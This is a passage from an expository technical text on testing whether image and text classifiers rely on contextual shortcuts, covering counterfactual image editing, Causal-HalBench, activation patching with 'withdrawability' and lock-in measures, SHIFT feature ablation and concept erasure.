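Weng and colleagues also measured how well each classifier ranked diseased pictures above healthy ones, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the most biased pacemaker classifier, this score fell from .98 on test data that kept the training association to .58 on balanced data. They point out that such a drop doesn't show which shortcut the classifier used. If pictures with pacemakers usually also had text markers, either could be responsible. Editing only the pacemaker would distinguish between them, provided the classifier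 guiding the edit had not learned to recognise pacemakers by the text.

### Counterfactual explanations

Much of the literature uses "counterfactual" for a different procedure. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe counterfactual explainers as methods that look for a minimal change to a picture that would flip the classifier's decision. A test of the context instead applies an edit chosen in advance and measures its effect on the decision.

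Delzer and Bender mention a known case in which a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. To test this, an analyst would erase the tag, leave the horse unchanged and see whether the prediction changed. An explainer might erase the tag too, or it might alter the horse's head until the classifier gave another answer. Altering the head would show that it can affect the prediction, but wouldn't rule out that the tag does too.

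An explainer is also supposed to change the classifier's answer, even if the classifier ignores the context. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the classifier uses a shortcut, and someone has to look at what the explainer changed. Weng and colleagues add that the same picture can have many different explanations.

FastDiME produces a counterfactual explanation if the classifier under test guides the edit, and a test of the pacemaker if the pacemaker classifier guides it.

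Explanations are more useful when nobody knows what the shortcut might be, because Penzel and Denzler's method and the FastDiME test can only check a shortcut that someone already suspects. An explainer may reveal the tag in the corner, and an analyst can then test it on pictures chosen for that purpose. Delzer and Bender also found explanations useful for repair. Adding counterfactual pictures to the training data was the most consistently effective of the correction methods they compared.

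### Replacing one object in a scene

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, and they sometimes report objects that aren't there or miss objects that are. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these errors depend on which objects usually appear together. For instance, if skis mostly appear with people in a model's training images, the model may miss skis under a bear.

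Xu and colleagues start with photographs from COCO and choose an object to replace, such as a person on skis. Gemini, a vision-language model, picks a replacement that rarely appears with skis and writes a description of the new scene. A segmentation model marks the person, and an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of images, draws the replacement. After removing poor results by hand, the researchers had 757 originals, 1,387 edited pictures and 9,709 picture-question pairs.

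Their two causal measures use A = 1 for a right answer and A = 0 for a wrong one. With Q for the question and x′ for the edited picture, they are

average causal effect = E[A | do(X = x′), Q] − E[A | X, Q]

direct causal strength = E[A | do(X = x′), Q].

The first is the change in accuracy after the edit, and the second is simply the accuracy on edited pictures. From these, Xu and colleagues derive three scores:

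- The loss on present objects is how far accuracy falls when the question is about something that stays in the picture, such as the skis.
- The gain on absent objects is how far accuracy rises when the question is about something that often accompanies the person but is in neither picture. A large gain suggests that the person had led the model to report things that weren't there.
- The miss rate is how often the model fails to report the replacement, such as the bear.

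The table gives results for six of the nine models, in percentage points for the first two scores and per cent for the third.

| Model | Loss on present objects | Gain on absent objects | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4 |

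These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe the best systems of late 2026. All nine lost some accuracy on objects that had stayed in the picture, as they would if they relied on context. But the test compared untouched pictures with edited ones, so damage from the editing may account for some of the loss. Replacing the person with another person by the same method would have controlled for this, as same-class backgrounds do in ImageNet-9.

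The miss rate is weaker evidence about context because it doesn't compare two contexts. A model may miss the bear because bears rarely appear with skis, because the inpainting model drew it badly, or because the tested model tends to answer "no". The last explanation fits Qwen2.5-VL, which was right on 97.6% of questions about absent objects in the original pictures but only 70.0% of those about present ones. It doesn't fit InternVL2.5, which was right on 72.4% of questions about absent objects and 88.9% of those about present ones.

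Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to misleading associations because they learned from more data. The nine models tested also differ in design and in their tendency to answer "no", so comparing them can't establish this.

### Does the edit leave the object alone?

Xu and colleagues call their inpainting an approximation of the intervention, and acknowledge that it can disturb neighbouring objects. There is also a more general objection to edited images, which has four steps:

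1. An editor learns from ordinary pictures, in which objects and contexts are associated.
2. Ordinary pictures do not in general determine the result of an intervention.
3. An editor can therefore match its training pictures perfectly and still alter the object when someone asks it to change only the background.
4. A changed prediction may then be due to the altered object, so the test doesn't isolate the direct effect of the context.

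Suppose all the hares in the training pictures are white on snow and brown on grass. We ask two image-editing models to change the grass to snow in a picture of a brown hare. One leaves the hare brown and the other turns it white. Both models could fit the training pictures equally well, because none of those pictures shows a brown hare on snow.

The second step rests on the causal hierarchy theorem, which separates questions about what goes together, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. Data that are enough to answer one kind of question are almost never enough to answer the next. Pan and Bareinboim applied the theorem to counterfactual image editing. According to the summary in Penzel and Denzler's supplement, a model that has learned its training distribution correctly may still have the wrong causal structure. Penzel and Denzler suspect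 that this is why their background edits changed the animals.

The first step isn't strictly true of their editor, which was trained on pairs of pictures from before and after an edit. But another image generator made those pairs, so any errors it made in changing only the background could carry over to the editor.

The third step says what can happen, not how often it does. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, provide some evidence from medical images. They wanted edited pictures for training classifiers rather than for testing them, but the editing problem is the same. They compared three ways of deciding what else should change when someone changes one variable:

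- The deterministic method keeps every other variable at its original value.
- The undirected method adjusts the others to fit the associations in the data, in either direction.
- The causal method adjusts only the variables that a given causal graph places downstream.

In their graph for chest X-rays, age affects both lung volume and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the fluid reduces lung volume. Changing the lung volume should therefore leave the fluid unchanged. With the undirected method, the fluid wrongly appeared or disappeared in 56% of cases. The deterministic and causal methods are meant to prevent this, but it still happened in 32% and 31% of cases, respectively.

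A classifier for pleural effusion could easily fail a test with such pictures without using lung volume as a shortcut. The true error rates may be lower, though, because Ibrahim and colleagues use trained predictors to measure variables in the edited pictures. A predictor that had learned to associate small lungs with fluid could wrongly detect a change in the fluid when only lung volume had changed.

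A causal graph helps only if it is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues also made coloured digits by a process they had designed, then gave the causal method a graph with the arrows reversed. In each case, it did about as badly as the worse of the other two methods.

A shortcut test needs less causal knowledge than these editors are meant to supply. A real hare might turn white in winter, and a faithful prediction of winter would then show a white hare on snow. The tester wants a brown hare on snow, however unlikely that is, because the test has to hold the object fixed. The theorem means that training data can't guarantee this result, but a tester can still check whether a particular edit achieved it.

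### Checking edits and retaking photographs

The simplest check is to look at the pictures. This would catch the white hare and the replaced cat, but a person may not notice a slight change in texture that affects a network. Discarding failed edits can also bias the result. If the editor fails more often on animals with unclear outlines, the remaining pictures show mostly animals with clear outlines, and the background may matter less for those.

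A second check is to measure unintended changes. FastDiME's mask keeps most of the picture close to the original, and an analyst can verify this by comparing the pixels outside the edited area. Xu and colleagues cropped each edited area and used CLIP to score how well it matched the names of the old and new objects. The average score fell from 26.5 to 22.4 for the old object and rose from 20.6 to 27.5 for the new one. These scores show that the replacement usually worked, but they don't measure whether the skis stayed the same.

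A separate classifier can also check whether the object still looks like the same kind of thing, although it may have learned the same shortcut as the classifier under test. Weng and colleagues faced a similar problem with the classifier that guides their edits. If pacemakers are more common in diseased patients, that classifier could learn signs of disease along with the pacemaker, and an edit that removes the pacemaker might also remove those signs. They therefore trained it only on pictures of diseased patients.

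Taking another photograph is the most direct way to avoid editing mistakes. Penzel and Denzler put a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable in front of a neutral background and photographed each through a full rotation. They measured how closely CLIP matched each photograph to ten descriptions of each animal.

CLIP identified every toy correctly throughout the rotation, but the strength of the match varied with the angle. For the stegosaurus, the match was strongest from the side and weakest from the front or back. All the effects were significant by the permutation test. The test used no generative model, so the toy itself can't have changed between photographs.

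This experiment tested orientation, not background. The same equipment could test the background if someone kept the toy, camera and lamps fixed and changed what stood behind the toy. Even then, a red cloth behind the toy would reflect some red light onto it and slightly change its pixels. Retaking photographs is also slow and works only for things that people can put in front of a camera again, so it is poorly suited to testing a pacemaker.

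## Tests that change the context inside the network

A test that changes the picture involves only the classifier's input and output. Anyone with the network's weights can also study the steps in between. The network works in layers, and each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The numbers a layer produces for a particular picture are its internal state, or representation.

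### Representing the context and relying on it

Researchers often study an internal state with a probe, a small classifier they train to read some property from the state, such as whether the background is land or water. If the probe is right much more often than chance, the layer represents the background, but the network may still not rely on the background for its answer.

A probe can predict the background even when the classifier does not use it. Classifier A, the invented one, uses only the bird, so changing the background has no effect on it. Yet on ordinary test pictures, a probe could guess "water" whenever A answers "waterbird" and be right about the background 93.2% of the time.

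Balancing the pictures fixes this case, because the same probe would be right only half the time if each bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. But suppose another network has a layer with one number for the bird and one for the background, and its last step multiplies the background number by zero. A probe on that layer can read the background perfectly, even from balanced pictures, although the network's answer doesn't depend on the background.

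*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that researchers train the probe and the network separately, so a probe can reveal a correlation but not whether the network uses the property. Some studies therefore changed the network's internal states and measured the effect on its output. One found that probes can identify features the network uses, but another found that they don't always.

Gröbner, Arnold and Clement named their 2026 workshop paper on image classifiers, *Representation Is Not Reliance*, after this distinction. They used an automated method to find visual patterns that might serve as shortcuts in a network trained on biased data. These patterns helped predict the label in biased data but not after the association changed. The researchers could still distinguish the same patterns in a network trained without the bias. When they restored the biased mix of pictures, the patterns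 in this second network predicted the label again.

We should expect that last result from any network that represents the pattern, because the association is in the pictures, so it doesn't show that the second network relies on the pattern. The paper's interventions are better evidence of reliance. Gröbner and colleagues report that weakening the shortcut patterns changed how much predictions depended on them.

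A feature's prominence in a layer is also a poor guide to its effect. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The researchers changed a layer's state using the difference between its typical state with a feature present and with it absent. The hard feature accounted for less of the layer's variation, yet much smaller changes were enough to flip the network's answer about it.

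*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), a large study of crop photographs, also found that what neurons respond to does not necessarily indicate how much a classifier depends on context. A neuron here is one of the units whose outputs make up a layer's state. Earlier work had found that, in six of eight agricultural datasets, networks could classify small, mostly background patches of the pictures better than chance. The study examined what individual neurons respond to in such patches, using five datasets with high, moderate or low context bias.

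They measured properties of each patch, such as its edges and texture, and used a program to search for logical descriptions of the patches that activate a neuron. They then tested these descriptions on new images. Of 48,013 neuron-property pairs, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. The pass rate averaged 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones.

The share of neurons with a confirmed description didn't rise consistently with context bias. The sugarcane dataset, with moderate bias, had the highest rate (40.5%), and the cassava dataset, with high bias, had the lowest (19.2%). Dalal and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different aspects of a network. A low rate could also mean that the chosen properties don't describe what the neurons respond to. The rates count only associations, so a neuron that responds to soil texture may have no influence on the predicted disease, and testing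 for influence requires changing the neuron's activity.

### Setting an internal state

If H is the state at some layer, the causal graph contains the path

C → X → H → Ŷ.

Setting H to a chosen value intervenes on a variable between the image and the prediction, but not necessarily on the context.

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) doesn't treat the representation as a separate causal variable, because the pixels determine it completely, without the random disturbance that a causal model gives each variable. Interventions on the representation are still well defined in the paper as "functional interventions", which set a variable by a rule instead of to a fixed value. But a tester can also set a layer's values to any numbers, including combinations that no picture would produce.

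A change to H must meet three conditions before we can read it as a change of context:

- The new state is one that a different context would have produced. Setting neurons to zero or adding noise can easily violate this.
- Whatever the state contains about the object stays the same.
- The change covers every part of the state through which the context affects the answer.

Suppose we run the network on a picture of a duck on water and replace the whole state at one layer with the state from a picture of the same duck on land. If the two pictures are a good matched pair, all three conditions hold. But the result is the network's ordinary output for the duck on land, which we could have found without changing its state. To learn something new, we have to replace only part of the state, and then the third condition may fail.

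### Replacing the background's states

Researchers call the replacement of part of a state "activation patching". Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use it to find out how deep into a network the context still acts through its original location. On Waterbirds, their procedure has five steps:

1. Take a matched pair, x and x′, with the same bird pasted on its original background and on one of the opposite type.
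2. Run the network on both and record its states at every layer, h⁺ for x and h⁻ for x′.
3. Mark the positions in each layer that correspond to the background. This mask M is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere.
4. At one layer, combine the two states into (1 − M) · h⁺ + M · h⁻, which keeps the original state at the bird's positions and takes the other state everywhere else.
5. Let the network finish its calculation from there and record the score.

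They repeat the last two steps at 17 points in ResNet-50 and 13 in ViT-B/16, each time starting from the original recordings. On UrbanCars, where each picture has two contexts, they test the background and the second object separately.

Their main measure is "withdrawability":

W = [z(x) − z(after the swap)] ÷ [z(x) − z(x′)],

where z is the score of the class that the network predicts for x. The denominator is the direct effect of the context for that picture, and W is the fraction of it that the swap reproduces. For example, take a duck with a "waterbird" score of 6 on water and 2 on land. If swapping the background's states at an early layer gives a score of 2.4, then W = 3.6 ÷ 4 = .9. If the same swap at a late layer gives 5.6, then W = .1.

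The other measure, "locality", describes where the two runs differ:

L = size of the differences at the background's positions ÷ size of the differences at all positions.

If the differences add up to 30 at the background's positions and 10 at the bird's, L is .75. A low L means the background changed the network's state mostly at the bird's positions, but those changes may or may not affect the answer.

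Wang and Lu call a context "locked in" once W is .20 or less at three consecutive points. In the table, an onset of 0 is the first point they tested and 1 is the last.

| Dataset | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median onset | Middle half of onsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | .61 | .54 to .69 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | .57 | .50 to .65 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | .66 | .57 to .75 |
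| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | .62 | .54 to .71 |

In most pairs, replacing the background's states a little past the middle of the network no longer undoes much of the background's effect, which by then reaches the answer mainly through other parts of the state. Lock-in was also common on two other datasets, Spawrious and ImageNet-9, occurring in 83.8% to 88.9% of pairs.

Image tests can't provide this kind of information. Two classifiers could both lose 4 points when the duck moves to land, one because the background changes how its early layers represent the duck, and the other because a late layer adds up evidence from duck and water. A developer might want to repair them differently. But W is a fraction of an effect that someone must first measure with a matched pair of images, so the swap can't replace the image test. The swap also requires access to the network's internal states,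 which the buyer of a finished classifier may not have.

### What the lock-in rates mean

The percentages in the table cover only pairs in which changing the context lowered the score of the predicted class by at least 0.5, so they don't measure how often classifiers rely on context. Wang and Lu needed some such rule because W is meaningless when its denominator is close to zero. About half of the pairs that had passed their quality checks (51.4%) met this condition. Lock-in occurred in about 90% of these, or roughly 46% of all the pairs that passed the checks.

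Part of the fall in W also follows from the design of the vision transformer. At the first point, the state is little more than the picture cut into patches, so swapping the background's patches nearly recreates the second picture, and W has to be close to 1. ViT-B/16 predicts the label from the class token, a summary representation with no position in the picture, and Wang and Lu never swap that token. Swapping patches after the last layer therefore can't change the prediction, and W has to be 0 there.

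The finding for this network is therefore only how early the fall happens. The median onset of .57 corresponds to about the seventh of the network's 12 blocks. By then, the class token and the bird's patches have taken up most of the background's effect.

ResNet-50 gives a stricter test because it has no class token and calculates the class scores from the average of its last state over all positions. At the last layer, W is therefore exactly the share of the context's effect that arrives through the context's own positions. If W were .20 there, 80% of the background's effect would arrive through the positions over the bird, even though these usually cover a small part of the picture. The definition of lock-in allows W to rise again later, but Wang and Lu describe it as staying low. That would be surprising, and the only evidence so far is one preprint.

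They also report that locality declined before lock-in began in 79.6% to 88.5% of pairs, and they interpret this as two stages, in which the context's influence first spreads and only later escapes local control. But they date the decline in locality from when it has fallen to half its initial value, and lock-in from when W has fallen to a fifth. If both measures fell at the same rate, locality would still reach its threshold first.

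Several checks support the narrower claim that the context's effect moves away from its original location. Replacing a background with another of the same type didn't produce the same pattern, and neither did swapping states at random positions. When Wang and Lu enlarged the swapped area, lock-in began later but remained common.

The onset for a single picture is only approximate. Wang and Lu measured the onsets of 2,312 pictures with two different replacement backgrounds. Pictures with an early onset under one background tended to have an early onset under the other (a rank correlation of .79), but the two onsets differed by a median of .11 of the network's depth. That difference is large because the middle half of all onsets spans only .15 to .18 of the depth.

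According to the paper's subtitle, classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". In these tests, every layer before the swap has processed the original background, and other parts of the network's state already contain the results. Removing the background from the picture itself would eliminate its effect by definition. Wang and Lu state the conclusion more carefully in the text, where lock-in means only that changing the original location no longer removes the effect.

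### Correcting the state before lock-in

Wang and Lu also built a correction method called Evidence Reset. One small network chooses a layer for each picture, and another fills in the background's states at that layer with an estimate of what they might have been without the misleading context. Averaged over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, accuracy on the worst combination of object and context rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars.

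They use this method to check whether lock-in matters in practice. Among pairs with lock-in, the layer where the correction worked best came before the onset in 83.4% to 91.0% of cases. A layer chosen at random would come before a typical onset about 60% of the time. However, the network that fills in the states was trained only at layers before each picture's onset, so it would probably do worse at later layers even if lock-in did not matter.

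The accuracy figures also need caution, because the paper gives two different ones for Waterbirds with the correct background outline. One is 93.8%, and the other, from a separate test of how wrong outlines affect accuracy, is 85.4%. The lower figure is close to the method's average over both datasets (85.6%), so it may be a reporting mistake.

On UrbanCars, resetting only the background did not reduce the second object's influence, which was 1.05 times its original size by Wang and Lu's measure. Accuracy on the worst combination was 68.1% after this reset. Resetting the background and then the second object raised that accuracy to 80.1%.

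### Switching off parts of the network

Activation patching needs a context with a location in the picture. When the context has no fixed location, researchers can look for the parts of the network that represent it and switch them off. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) does this for text classifiers that use actors' names as a shortcut when classifying film reviews. It identifies attention heads (components that determine which words the network combines) that focus on the names and shift the prediction towards a label before the network has processed the whole review. Deactivating these heads reduces the shortcut's influence.

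A single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off can remove more than the shortcut. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) therefore use sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. These additional networks rewrite a layer's state as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is usually easier to interpret than a neuron.

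The SHIFT method first estimates which features affect the classifier's answer. A person then looks at what activates each of these features and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. SHIFT sets the irrelevant ones to zero.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier, built on a small language model, that told professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On test data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the original classifier identified the profession correctly about 62% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender about 87% of the time. After SHIFT, accuracy on profession was about 88%, and the match with gender was about 54%, close to chance. Retraining the classifier with the features still switched off raised its accuracy to about 93%, roughly as accurate as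 a classifier trained on balanced data.

Reweighting can't help here because the training data lack overlap, with no female professors or male nurses. SHIFT gets the missing information from the person who judges the features. That person chooses what counts as context, as an analyst does before an image test, and could choose wrongly. For example, a feature that responds to the word "nursing" in women's biographies might seem to concern the profession but still carry information about gender.

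The evidence comes from text, where a person can read the passages that activate a feature. In a bird classifier, a feature might respond to both blue-grey ripples on water and blue-grey feathers. Switching it off would then change the information about the bird, which the test requires to stay the same.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tries to remove a property from a layer without identifying any neurons or features. In its simplest form, researchers train a linear probe, which predicts the property from a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. If w is the list of weights, scaled to length 1, they replace each state h with

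h′ = h − (h · w) w.

Removing the part of the state that lies in the probe's direction may not be enough, because a new probe might still find the property in another direction. INLP therefore trains probes and removes their directions repeatedly. LEACE instead calculates a single transformation that prevents linear probes from recovering the property while changing the state as little as possible.

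Erasure can remove too much when object and context are correlated. In the bird example, any state that identifies the bird also lets a probe guess the background with 95% accuracy, so making the background unreadable would require erasing the bird as well. A drop in accuracy afterwards would be weak evidence that the classifier had relied on the background. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the probe on balanced pictures, if they have enough of them. Belinkov also describes training a second probe to protect properties that should stay.

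Erasure can also remove too little, because a linear probe can't detect everything that a network can use. Suppose two numbers in a layer are each +1 or −1. They are equal when the background is water and opposite when it is land, and all four combinations are equally common. Each number then averages zero on both backgrounds, so a linear probe with standard training gives both a weight of zero. But a later layer can still recover the background by multiplying the two numbers.

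Wang and Lu add that an effect may remain because it is spread over other parts of the network or because later steps have already used it. So they separately measure whether a probe can still detect the context and how much the prediction differs from the prediction for the matched picture without that context. Even when the probe can no longer detect the context, the classifier can still give the duck a different score on land.
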